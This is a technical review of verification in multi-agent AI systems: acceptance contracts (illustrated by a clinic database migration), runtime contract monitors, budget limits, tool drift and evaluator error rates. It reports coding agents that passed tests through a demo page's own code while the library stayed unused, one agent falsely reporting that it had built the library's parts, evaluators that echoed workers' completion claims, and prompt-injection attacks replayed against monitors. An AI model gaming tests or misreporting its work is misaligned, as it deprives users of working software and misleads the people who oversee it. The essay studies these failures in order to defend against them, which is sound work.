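| One agent, GPT-4o-mini | 61.2% | 81.1% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| One agent, GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Planner and workers, no checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| The same with a general judge | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
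| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |
| VeriMAP without replanning | 75.4% | 91.2% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |

The general judge could compare the output only with the subtask's instruction. VeriMAP beat that design by about 12 points on the two hardest sets, which is good evidence for checks written in advance. Some of the gain may instead come from VeriMAP passing results between agents in a fixed format, while the version without checks passes raw text.

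VeriMAP's lead over the stronger single agent is much less convincing. VeriMAP scored 40.5% against 36.5% on BigCodeBench-Hard, a difference of three tasks, and the difference on Olympiads was two problems out of 500. VeriMAP also generally cost more per task, and the single agent got no extra attempts to compensate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that VeriMAP would beat the best single agent on an equal budget.

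Much of VeriMAP's score on the hardest tasks came from replanning. Without it, VeriMAP did worse than the GPT-4.1 agent on both BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads. In the version with a general judge, replanning added nothing on BigCodeBench-Hard, because a system replans only after a check fails and this judge must have accepted every wrong program. The system solved 28% of the tasks, and the judge accepted wrong programs on the other 72%.

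VeriMAP's own checks cut false acceptances on BigCodeBench-Hard to 23% of tasks, but they also rejected correct programs on 22%. On Olympiads, VeriMAP got 59% of the problems wrong, and its checks accepted wrong answers on 55% of all problems. One reason is that the system keeps trying until its checks pass, so most of the errors left at the end are ones that its checks can't detect.

The results also depended on which model did the planning. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP scored 68.4% on Olympiads, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, compared with 84.4% for Sonnet 4 alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already very good at a task, planning the task well can be harder than doing it. This fits Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.6.

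### Who should write the criteria

In Rajasekaran's harness, the worker proposed the criteria and the evaluator reviewed them. This lets the agent that will do the work say what is practical. But if the worker overlooks something, such as the clinic's notes, its proposal will omit it too, and the evaluator has to notice the gap.

When the planner alone writes the criteria, it can take the whole job into account. VeriMAP does this, as does the harness for mathematical proofs in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026). In that harness, the planner writes each sprint contract, the worker carries it out, and the evaluator's verdict is final. But if the planner misunderstands the task, it can put the same mistake in both the instruction and the check. The check then passes a worker that follows the mistaken instruction and fails one that does what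 the user wanted.

The user can also write the criteria. In a later Anthropic product, described in the company's *Define outcomes*, the user supplies a list of criteria and a separate grader checks the work against them. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) give the example of a research brief whose grader opens every cited web page and checks every quotation. Letting users write the criteria works well when they know what they need and remember to write it down.

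Often the necessary knowledge isn't in the request. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checks for other agents' work, partly by collecting rules of the field that the task leaves out. When the researchers removed this step, the system's score for correct verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.47 on customer-service conversations but didn't change on software repairs.

The clinic's migration is more like customer service in this respect, because the receptionists know rules that nobody has written down. So the planner, which can inspect the old database, should draft the criteria, and someone at the clinic should correct and approve them. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in software development, where people still approve contract changes when the stakes are high.

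### How detailed the criteria should be

Detailed criteria make faults easier to find and fix, but every criterion is another chance to reject good work. If the evaluator wrongly fails each of 27 criteria 1% of the time, independently, a flawless sprint has a 24% chance of failing. VeriMAP ran about 17 checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard and required all of them to pass, which may help explain why it rejected so many correct programs.

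More checks aren't necessarily better. Without the part that helps it turn rules and evidence into verdicts, Veritas wrote more checks and rejected more correct work.

The criteria should also cover more than whether the result works. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether coding agents can handle a senior engineer's responsibilities. More than half of the criteria that decide its results concern something other than working code. An agent can fail for not pointing out a risk or for overstating what it has done. The strongest agents passed only about half of their attempts.

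The wording of the criteria matters because the worker reads them too. In an earlier experiment with web pages, Rajasekaran told his agents that the best designs were "museum quality", and the pages began to look alike. The criteria improved even the first drafts, before the evaluator had given any feedback.

### Specifying the result or the method

Rajasekaran specified what the agents had to deliver and let them work out how. VeriMAP's planner controls more of the method, because it decides the subtasks and the format of each result, but its workers still choose how to use their tools. A worker that chooses its own method can find a better one than the planner would have, but it can also pass the checks without delivering what the user asked for.

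*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers asked two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of parts that other programs can reuse. The researchers had 222 tests of how the table should behave. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it.

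In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked and see the name and result of each one, but not its code. Eleven of these runs passed at least 221 tests. In seven of the eleven, however, the demonstration page had its own code for functions such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent delivered no library while reporting that it had built the parts. In the twelfth run, the agent never used the tests and built a real library that passed 161.

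To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the resizing code in two of the libraries. Then 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed in a run where the page used the library, but all 29 still passed in a run where the page had its own code.

The instructions for every run required reusable parts, but none of the tests checked for them. The experiment had only 18 runs on one task, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does suggest that an evaluator should test the deliverable the way the user will use it, for example by writing a new page that relies on the library.

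The clinic could have the same problem if a worker built a booking page that reads appointments from the old database. The page would pass every test and then stop working when the clinic switched the old system off. To catch this, the evaluator has to disconnect the old database before testing the page.

A contract should restrict the method when the method could do harm. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that plans for software changes specify which files the agent may edit, which operations are risky, and at which points the agent can undo its work. Some developers write such limits in formal languages that software can check while the agents work. For the clinic, the most important limit is that the worker must never write to the old database, because the clinic needs it intact if the migration goes wrong.

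### A contract for the clinic

*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, divides each request into a goal, the form of the deliverable, constraints and resources. The same headings suit the clinic's migration. It also helps to state what the job excludes, as *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* recommends.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Staff can run all appointments from the new system without losing anything they rely on in the old records |
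| Deliverables | The 10,000 records in the new system, a booking page, and a list showing where the contents of each old field went |
| Constraints | The worker has read-only access to the old database and sends nothing to patients |
| Resources | A test installation of the new system, and a receptionist who can answer questions |
| Not included | Billing records and staff accounts |

The evaluator accepts the work only if it meets all six of these criteria:

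1. The new system has exactly one record for each of the 10,000 record numbers in the old database.
2. Every name, date, time and phone number matches the evaluator's own copy of the old data, apart from changes of format that the contract lists.
3. Every old field that contains any data has a place in the new system, unless the clinic's manager has agreed in writing to drop it.
4. Every free-text note the clinic keeps appears word for word on the screen that staff see before they phone a patient.
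5. With the old database disconnected, a test booking appears once in the new system and makes that time unavailable to others.
6. The worker's report lists every record it skipped or changed.

The planner drafts the contract after inspecting the old database, the worker can object before starting work, and the manager signs the final version. The evaluator writes its own comparison program instead of using the worker's. After three failed attempts, the job goes back to the planner. Once work has begun, only the manager can change a criterion, so the others can't lower the standard when the job turns out to be hard.

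For the fourth criterion, the evaluator uses a program to compare all the notes, then opens 50 records to see what appears on the screen. It should choose these from the records that have notes. If only 200 of the 10,000 records have one, a random sample of 50 would contain no notes about 36% of the time.

The third criterion protects the notes even if nobody thinks of them while writing the contract. The old database has text in a field that the new system lacks, so the worker has to ask the manager what to do. But the contract doesn't mention automatic reminder calls, so if the new system makes them, it could phone a patient at home even though the receptionist's screen correctly displays the note.

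## Contracts that software can check while agents work

The clinic's evaluator applies its six criteria when the migration is finished, which is too late to enforce some of the contract's other terms. A worker that deletes part of the old database, or texts 10,000 patients by mistake, has done the damage before the evaluator starts. Software has to check those terms before each action takes effect, so someone has to write them in a form a program can evaluate.

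### Design by contract

Programmers have long done this for ordinary software. In design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer described in 1992, a precondition must be true before a component runs, a postcondition must be true when it finishes, and an invariant must stay true from one operation to the next. For a program that copies the clinic's records, the precondition could be that every old record has a number. The postcondition could be that the new system has one record for each number, and the invariant could be that the old database never changes.

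Contracts of this form also help programmers join components, because one component's postcondition can meet the next one's precondition (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*). The clinic's booking page needs a valid date and length for every appointment, or it will offer times that are already taken. If the copying program's postcondition covers dates and lengths, whoever builds the page doesn't have to study the copying program. If it covers only the number of records, the planner can see before either program runs that it doesn't guarantee what the page needs.

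A component can satisfy its postcondition while also making other changes. For example, a tool that moves one appointment might also delete another. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, a 2026 audit, therefore adds "frame clauses" to its contracts for agents' tools. These clauses require everything outside a tool's advertised effect to stay the same.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts Meyer's terms to agents. Preconditions become the evidence and authority the agent needs. A postcondition becomes a set of acceptable outcomes, since an agent can do a job properly in many ways. Invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces.

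Song's contracts also distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. Suppose a worker asks the old database whether a patient has a note, and the request times out. A program that ignored this distinction would record "no note", and the clinic would later phone the patient at home. Under Song's rules, each required item is resolved, empty, failed or out of date. Unless it is resolved, the agent must withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person. An empty result counts as "no note" only if the contract specifies that the source is complete enough. This is sensible, but Song supports it only with constructed examples, not a controlled experiment.

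### How a monitor follows a rule

Many rules depend on the order of an agent's actions. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, express such rules as assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers developed for systems that combine software with physical machinery. A contract is a triple (V, A, G):

- V is the set of facts the monitor can test, such as which tool the agent is calling and with what amount.
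- A is the assumption, a condition that the agent's environment has to meet.
- G is the guarantee, which the agent has to keep as long as the assumption holds.

A session satisfies the contract if A is false or G is true. Xiao and colleagues use refunds as an example. Suppose A is that the policy service returns valid approvals, and G is

always (refund → an approval came earlier and the amount is at most $42)

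The monitor sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call before it runs:

| Step | Proposed call | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | The rule doesn't apply | Runs |
| 2 | Refund $30 | No approval yet | Blocked |
| 3 | Request approval | The policy service approves | Runs |
| 4 | Refund $50 | Approved, but above $42 | Blocked |
| 5 | Refund $30 | Approved and within the limit | Runs |

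The monitor only has to store whether an approval has arrived, so checking each call takes no more work in a long session than in a short one. It removes blocked calls from its record and sends the agent an alternative, such as asking for approval first. If the policy service returned an invalid approval, the monitor would report a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

In this example, the agent could make another $30 refund at step 6, because the limit applies to each refund separately. To limit the total, the contract needs a counter that adds up the refunds. A duty to act later, such as confirming every refund, can't be violated while the session is unfinished, because the agent may still fulfill it. The monitor therefore reminds the agent of outstanding duties at the end of the session, and the contract fails if the agent leaves any undone.

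Xiao and colleagues tested their monitor on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven fields:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
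| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contract monitor | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

With a smaller model, the written instructions led the agent to block only 45% of forbidden tasks, but the monitor still blocked 98%. The monitor doesn't depend on the agent's model, so an operator can apply one set of contracts to all agents that use the same tools.

These results come from favourable conditions. SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured sets of conditions, so Xiao and colleagues could translate them directly into contracts. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software they adapted to build the monitor. On another customer-service benchmark, they had to leave out rules that depend on facts in a company database, and kept the 37 that a monitor can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls.

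They also replayed recorded attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page is meant to redirect an agent. The contracts reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that the monitor missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, some attacks only distracted the agent from its task. Likewise, a monitor at the clinic could stop a worker from writing to the old database, but it couldn't make the worker ask about an overlooked note.

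### Allowing for random behaviour

Blocking works well when one call plainly breaks a rule, but less well for rules about tone or accuracy, because language models choose their words partly at random and even a good agent will sometimes break such rules. The strictest definition of satisfying a contract requires every rule to hold at every step of every run the agent could produce. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, considers this too demanding for agents built on language models and gives a probabilistic definition instead.

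Bhardwaj's contracts separate hard constraints from soft ones. A single violation of a hard constraint, such as "never write to the old database", breaks the contract. An agent may violate a soft constraint, such as "keep the progress log up to date", as long as it recovers quickly. The contract can list corrective actions for each soft constraint. If it lists none for the situation, the monitor calls in a person or the agent in charge.

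Let h(t) be the share of hard constraints that hold at step t, and s(t) the share of soft constraints. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of T steps if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start, both of these are true:

- Pr[h(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T] ≥ p
- Pr[for every t with s(t) < 1 − δ, some t′ from t to min(t + k, T) has s(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p

In words, the agent has a probability of at least p of never breaking a hard constraint. It also has a probability of at least p of recovering within k steps each time the share of broken soft constraints exceeds δ. Suppose the clinic sets ten soft constraints, with δ at 0.1 and k at 3. The worker may break one at any time. If it breaks two at step 40, at least nine must hold again by step 43.

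The soft guarantee allows s(t) to drop below 1 − δ, as Bhardwaj and colleagues warn, and its definition tolerates frequent lapses. If k is 3, an agent could exceed the tolerance for three steps, recover for one, and repeat this throughout the session. It would satisfy the contract while being out of tolerance three quarters of the time, so a user who cares about this should also limit the number of lapses.

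Bhardwaj shows how much recovery can help. If an agent complies at each step with probability q and recovers from a violation with probability r, the chance that it recovers from all its violations over T steps is at least

1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With q at 99%, r at 95% and T at 100, the agent has at least a 95% chance of recovering from every violation, compared with a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent steps without one. The formula doesn't assume that steps are independent, because it adds up the chances of an unrepaired violation at each step. But it doesn't help with hard constraints, because recovery comes too late for them. To have a 99% chance of keeping a hard constraint for 100 independent steps, an agent must have about a 99.99% chance of complying at each step.

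The result also depends on how well the agent recovers. Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models, and recovery rates ranged from 17% to 100%. At the lowest rate, the formula guarantees only a 17% chance of recovering from every violation. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%.

In the same experiment, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is weak evidence that contracts improve behaviour, because the agents without contracts had no monitor to detect violations. For chains of agents, Bhardwaj multiplies the individual agents' chances of success. This assumes that the agents fail independently, which Bhardwaj and colleagues later found to be false for two agents running on the same model.

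### Agent Contracts and delegated budgets

An agent can follow every behavioural rule and still use far too many resources. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a four-agent research system in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, until a $47,000 bill arrived.

Ye and Tan define a contract as a list of seven parts, (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). For the job of copying the clinic's records, it could look like this:

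| Part | What it sets | Clinic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives | The old records |
| O, output | Form and minimum quality of the deliverable | 10,000 records in the new format |
| S, skills | Tools the agent may use | A database reader and the test installation |
| R, resources | Limits on tokens, tool calls and money | 50,000 tokens |
| T, time | Start and maximum duration | Two hours from the start |
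| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions for success | The clinic's six acceptance criteria |
| Ψ, termination | Events that end the contract in any case | Budget used up, time over or job cancelled |

A contract begins as a draft and becomes active when someone starts it and the resources are available. It then ends in exactly one of four ways. It is fulfilled if the work meets the success criteria, violated if the agent exhausts a resource first, expired if time runs out, and terminated if someone cancels it.

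The work meets the success criteria when the weights of the conditions it satisfies add up to at least a chosen threshold. This can hide a serious failure. If the clinic weighted its six conditions equally and set the threshold at 80%, a worker that lost the phone notes but met the other five conditions would score 83% and fulfill the contract. The threshold has to be 100% for conditions that the clinic can't do without.

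When a planner divides a job, it gives each worker a subcontract with its own budget. Ye and Tan's conservation rule is that the workers' budgets can't add up to more than the parent's. They suggest holding back 10–15% as a reserve and dividing the rest by expected difficulty. If B is the parent's budget, E the reserve and w_j the difficulty of worker j's task, that worker gets

b_j = (w_j / sum of all weights) × (B − E)

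Suppose the clinic's planner has 100,000 tokens and keeps 10,000 in reserve. It assigns a weight of 2 to reading the old database, 5 to copying the records and 2 to building the booking page. Splitting the rest by weight gives the three workers 20,000, 50,000 and 20,000 tokens.

If the reader finishes after using 12,000 tokens, its remaining 8,000 are added to the reserve, which grows to 18,000. The planner can now raise the copying worker's budget to as much as 68,000. The total is then 12,000 + 68,000 + 20,000 = 100,000. If the copying worker hires a helper to convert dates and gives it 15,000 tokens, those tokens come out of the copying worker's own budget. Agents therefore can't increase the total by creating more agents.

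A monitor outside the agent enforces the limits. After each action, it counts what the agent has used and stops the agent if it has reached a limit. Ye and Tan chose this over penalties because an agent that exists for only one task can't be punished afterwards.

### What Ye and Tan's experiments measured

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite:

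| Task | Contract | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems, with one agent writing and another reviewing | 50,000 tokens and up to 3 rounds | No token limit and up to 6 rounds | 90% fewer tokens |
| 50 research topics, with three agents in sequence | Token and search limits for each agent | No limits | No allocation exceeded the parent's budget |
| 50 logic puzzles | Medium reasoning and 90 seconds | A contract with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds | 86% solved, compared with 70% |
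| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | No contract | 23% fewer tokens at similar quality |

In the programming experiment, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The variance was 525 times lower, which means the standard deviation fell about 23-fold, from roughly 73,000 tokens to 3,200. Since the baseline's standard deviation was twice its mean, a large share of its tokens must have gone to a few very long runs, which a budget is meant to prevent.

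However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. The contract also halved the maximum number of rounds, and the agents under contract received running updates on how many tokens they had left. On average, they used only 7% of their token limit. Capping both groups at three rounds would have been a better test. The agents under contract solved 37 problems, compared with 42 for the baseline. This difference could be due to chance, but an experiment with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

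The research experiment unsurprisingly had no excessive allocations, because the software enforced that limit whenever it gave out a budget. The variance in research quality was 26.7 times lower under contract, but only 1.4 times lower excluding one disastrous baseline run. The puzzle experiment compared contracts only with each other, so it shows that more time and reasoning help but not that contracts do. In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything, while the same task succeeded under contract.

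### Overspending within one call

A monitor can count the tokens a model call uses only after the call ends. Suppose the clinic's copying worker has used 49,000 of its 50,000 tokens and makes a call that uses 12,000. The monitor can stop the next call, but the worker has already used 61,000. In Ye and Tan's research experiment, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. A planner that has given out its whole budget has no tokens left to cover such an overrun.

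Telling agents how many tokens they have left helps them economize, but Ye and Tan note that models often exceed tight budgets anyway. A stronger fix is to reserve the most tokens a call could use before the call starts. The software can calculate this maximum by measuring the input and capping the length of the answer. If a call could use 12,000 tokens, a worker with 1,000 left wouldn't be allowed to make it. This leaves some of the budget unused, because the worker has to stop when it has fewer than 12,000 tokens left. Ye and Tan also want model providers to let customers cancel an answer partway through and reserve tokens with a guaranteed limit.

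### Crashes that spend a budget twice

Careful allocation can also fail when agents lose contact with each other. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a coordinator that may authorize two payments:

1. The coordinator allows worker A and worker B to make one payment each.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
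4. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has crashed, and takes back A's unused permission.
5. B uses this permission to make another payment.
6. A's payment, which was only delayed, goes through.

The agents have now made three payments with permission for two, although every allocation looked correct at the time.

Zhu and Wang's repair is to treat an uncertain payment as spent. Before sending a payment, the worker reserves the most it could cost and attaches a key, so that a repeated request counts only once. The reserved amount then stays in quarantine until there is reliable proof that the payment succeeded or had no effect. If no proof ever arrives, the organization writes the amount off. At every moment, the books must balance:

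available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued

This rule can waste budget on payments that never happened. It also limits a worker that loses contact with the coordinator to the budget it already holds. Zhu and Wang prove that this limit is unavoidable. If two disconnected workers could both spend the same shared unit, neither could tell whether the other had already spent it.

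Some tests of the design used software that explores possible sequences of events in small versions of the system. Others ran two processes with a database and deliberately crashed the processes. The budget held in every case tested, and the tests caught a faulty version that refunded payments after a timeout. The tests didn't cover hosted language models or use in production, and the design works only if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the rules.

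### Tools that change behind their descriptions

A monitor that checks tool calls needs accurate information about what each tool does. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. An update can change what a tool does without changing its description.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, a study from 2026, found such a difference in DBHub, which gives agents access to databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 changed a database in response to a call that version 0.22.6 rejects. The clinic could lose the old records this way even though the monitor had approved only "read-only" calls. The clinic should give the worker a database account without write permission, so that the limit doesn't depend on the tool.

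Other changes appear in the description, but users can still miss them. If an agent creates a GitHub repository without specifying who can see it, version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with several versions had changed what they advertised, and two in five had done so silently.

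*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) proposes checking each tool call against an approved contract for that tool. The software makes ten checks, including the tool's name and version, the caller's permissions and the format of the input. When it starts, it also verifies that nobody has altered the approved description file. In Gupta's test, it flagged all 35 unsafe cases and let all ten safe ones through. But Gupta wrote the cases to exercise these checks, and acknowledges that the checks can't detect a tool whose behavior changes while its declarations stay the same.

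Mathematical proof doesn't remove this problem. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which agents submit proofs with their tool calls, and a theorem guarantees that every call the system allows complies with the contract. The guarantee depends on the system's models, so it applies only while the tools behave as modeled.

The clinic can detect such changes by testing the tool itself. In *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), software records a trusted tool's responses to a bank of test inputs when a user first approves the tool. Before later use, the software sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps that change every time. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks, and seven gave different responses even though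 the version number was fixed.

They also replaced an agent's tools with altered copies that had the same descriptions. The altered tools corrupted 15 of the agent's 16 tasks, and checking the tools first reduced this to nine. The agent's task success score was the same with and without the check, so the score alone would not have revealed the harm.

Random tests can miss a rare change. If an update affects one input in 100, 64 independent random tests have a 53% chance of missing it. A tool that drops only unusually long notes could pass these tests, so the clinic should include some long notes. Two of the altered tools in the agent experiment passed every time because none of the stored inputs triggered the change. A tool could also send patient data to a stranger while returning the right answers, and comparing responses would not detect it. To prevent that, the clinic has to control which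 outside addresses the tool can reach.

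## What a separate evaluator does to the error rate

Monitors and tool tests can stop a worker from writing to the old database, but a worker can obey every rule they enforce and still deliver bad records. The evaluator has to catch those records, but it also makes mistakes, so the clinic needs to know how often the work it accepts is wrong.

### The error rate among accepted work

The answer depends on three numbers:

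- e is the share of the worker's deliveries that are wrong.
- d, the detection rate, is the share of wrong deliveries that the evaluator rejects.
- f, the false-rejection rate, is the share of correct deliveries that it rejects.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose 1,000 clinics order the migration, and e is 20%, d is 80% and f is 10%. The workers get 200 migrations wrong, of which the evaluator rejects 160 and accepts 40. Of the 800 correct ones, it rejects 80 and accepts 720. It has then accepted 760 migrations, and 40 of them, or 5.3%, are wrong. In general, the error rate among accepted work is

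e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If the evaluator caught only 30% of errors, it would accept 140 wrong migrations along with the 720 correct ones, and the error rate would be 16.3%.

A clinic that receives accepted work faces a 5.3% risk that the work is wrong. This figure is easy to confuse with two others: the evaluator accepts 20% of wrong work, and false acceptances make up 4% of all deliveries. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the 4% as the chance that the work is wrong times the chance that the evaluator accepts wrong work.

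The evaluator multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − d)/(1 − f). In the example, the odds fall from one wrong migration for every 4 correct ones to one for every 18. If an evaluator accepts correct and wrong work equally often, the odds don't change, however many deliveries it rejects.

Rejecting work also doesn't help the clinics that ordered it. Adding an evaluator reduces the number of clinics that receive a system they can safely use from 800 to 720, and leaves 240 with nothing. To improve reliability, the organization has to redo the rejected work.

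### Retrying after a rejection

Suppose the worker starts again after each rejection and its attempts are independent. Each attempt has a chance s of acceptance (76% in the example). The worker needs 1/s attempts on average, or 1.32, and the chance that the accepted attempt is wrong is still 5.3%, as *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows in general. Reliability therefore rises from 80% to 94.7%, but only to 83.7% with the weaker evaluator.

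More retries can't raise reliability above that limit. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference between the limit and the worker's own success rate the "verifier gain", which is 14.7 points here. They compared this prediction with the results of actual retries for 144 pairings of a worker model and an evaluator model. The prediction matched the results more closely with up to ten attempts than with three. An operator can therefore estimate the benefit of retrying from a single round of checks.

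The calculation assumes that errors are random, so that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. A worker that drops a record because a connection failed will probably copy it next time, but one that leaves out the receptionists' notes because it thinks they don't matter will do so every time.

Suppose that half of the 200 wrong migrations come from misunderstandings that every attempt repeats, and that the evaluator has a separate 80% chance of catching the error each time. The results for 1,000 clinics then depend on how many attempts the organization allows:

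| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted | Error rate among accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 40 | 240 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 871 | 73 | 56 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 876 | 114 | 11 | 11.5% |

Allowing ten attempts instead of three produces five more correct migrations and 41 more false acceptances. Each wrong attempt gives the evaluator another chance to make a mistake, and after n wrong attempts the chance that it has accepted one is 1 − d^n. If d is 80%, that chance is 49% after three wrong attempts and 89% after ten. This is a good reason for the clinic's contract to send the job back to the planner after three failures. A fixed test for missing notes would avoid the problem, because it would reject the same omission every time.

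*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on programming problems. The problems' standard tests served as the evaluator, and a much larger set of tests showed which accepted programs were wrong. The error rate among accepted programs rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and the hard ones remained. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with free computing. These were older models, and the error rate rose much more slowly for some than for others. Weaker models also wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the larger set. Many of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how often they retried.

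An organization can set its limit by estimating these risks in advance. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) gives a statistical rule for when to stop searching, which keeps the expected share of wrong work below a level the user chooses.

Rerunning a check on unchanged work can also mislead. If a test sometimes passes faulty work by chance, repeating it until it passes will let faulty work through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every check of each version, so that people can see how many checks it took to pass.

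A majority vote of several verdicts from one evaluator doesn't always help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of answers are correct and the evaluator accepts 90% of the correct ones. Most of the wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted on any one check. After one check, 56% of accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote over very many checks, the share falls to 50%, because a wrong answer that the evaluator usually accepts will almost always win the vote.

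Finally, retrying the work, like resending a delayed payment, risks doing it twice. The clinic could end up with two copies of each appointment unless the first attempt had no effect or the system ignores repeats, the two conditions in *RetryBench* (2026).

### Measured accuracy of evaluators

Real evaluators often do much worse than the one in the example. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, ran teams with a planner, a worker and an evaluator on software and data tasks. The evaluator could read the requirements, the work and the worker's test logs, but it couldn't run anything. A program then graded the work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports similar counts for a final check on agents' retail and airline tasks. Putting both sets of counts into the formula gives these results:

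| Evaluator | Error rate before the check | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | Error rate among accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78% | 36% | 3% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 77% | 19% | 55% |
| Final check, retail | 60% | 39% | 17% | 42% |
| Final check, airline | 71% | 39% | 41% | 62% |

Gemini 3 Flash accepted wrong work almost as often as correct work, so its check barely changed the error rate. GPT-5.4 Mini was the best of the three models at telling correct work from wrong work, but most of the work it accepted was still wrong because the workers failed so often. The airline figures come from only 58 runs.

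Across all three models, the evaluators in *TeamBench* accepted 49.4% of wrong work and rejected 6.6% of correct work. Kim and colleagues found that some evaluators approved work without looking at the evidence, while others repeated the worker's claim that it had finished. Nearly half of all runs produced no valid verdict. Counting those as rejections would lower the share of wrong work accepted to 22.3%, but a missing verdict is also a system failure.

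In a separate experiment with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the evaluator raised the average score by 5.5 points. An evaluator can do this much harm if it asks for changes to work that was already correct. But Gemini 3 Flash was the least accurate evaluator of the three, so the result doesn't show that a more accurate one would lower the score.

People can be just as lenient when approval is easy. Kim and colleagues also ran 17 sessions in which one person worked with two agents, and 16 ended in approval. The median session lasted three minutes, and the work scored only 79% on average. The clinic runs the same risk when it asks a busy receptionist to sign off 10,000 records.

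Evaluators of web agents have also accepted many failures. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), between 35% and 39% of the runs that a GPT-4o mini judge counted as successes were failures, depending on the judge's input. When the judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Better design can help a great deal. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report that two older judges accepted at least 45% and at least 22% of failed runs, while their own accepted 1–8%. Their judge works as follows:

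1. It writes the criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did.
2. It picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, because a judge that looks at everything at once can miss a detail and one that looks only at the end can miss an earlier mistake.
3. It scores the run with and without the screenshots, which exposes claims that have no evidence behind them.
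4. It looks separately for side effects, such as an unrequested item in a shopping basket.
5. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got what they wanted.

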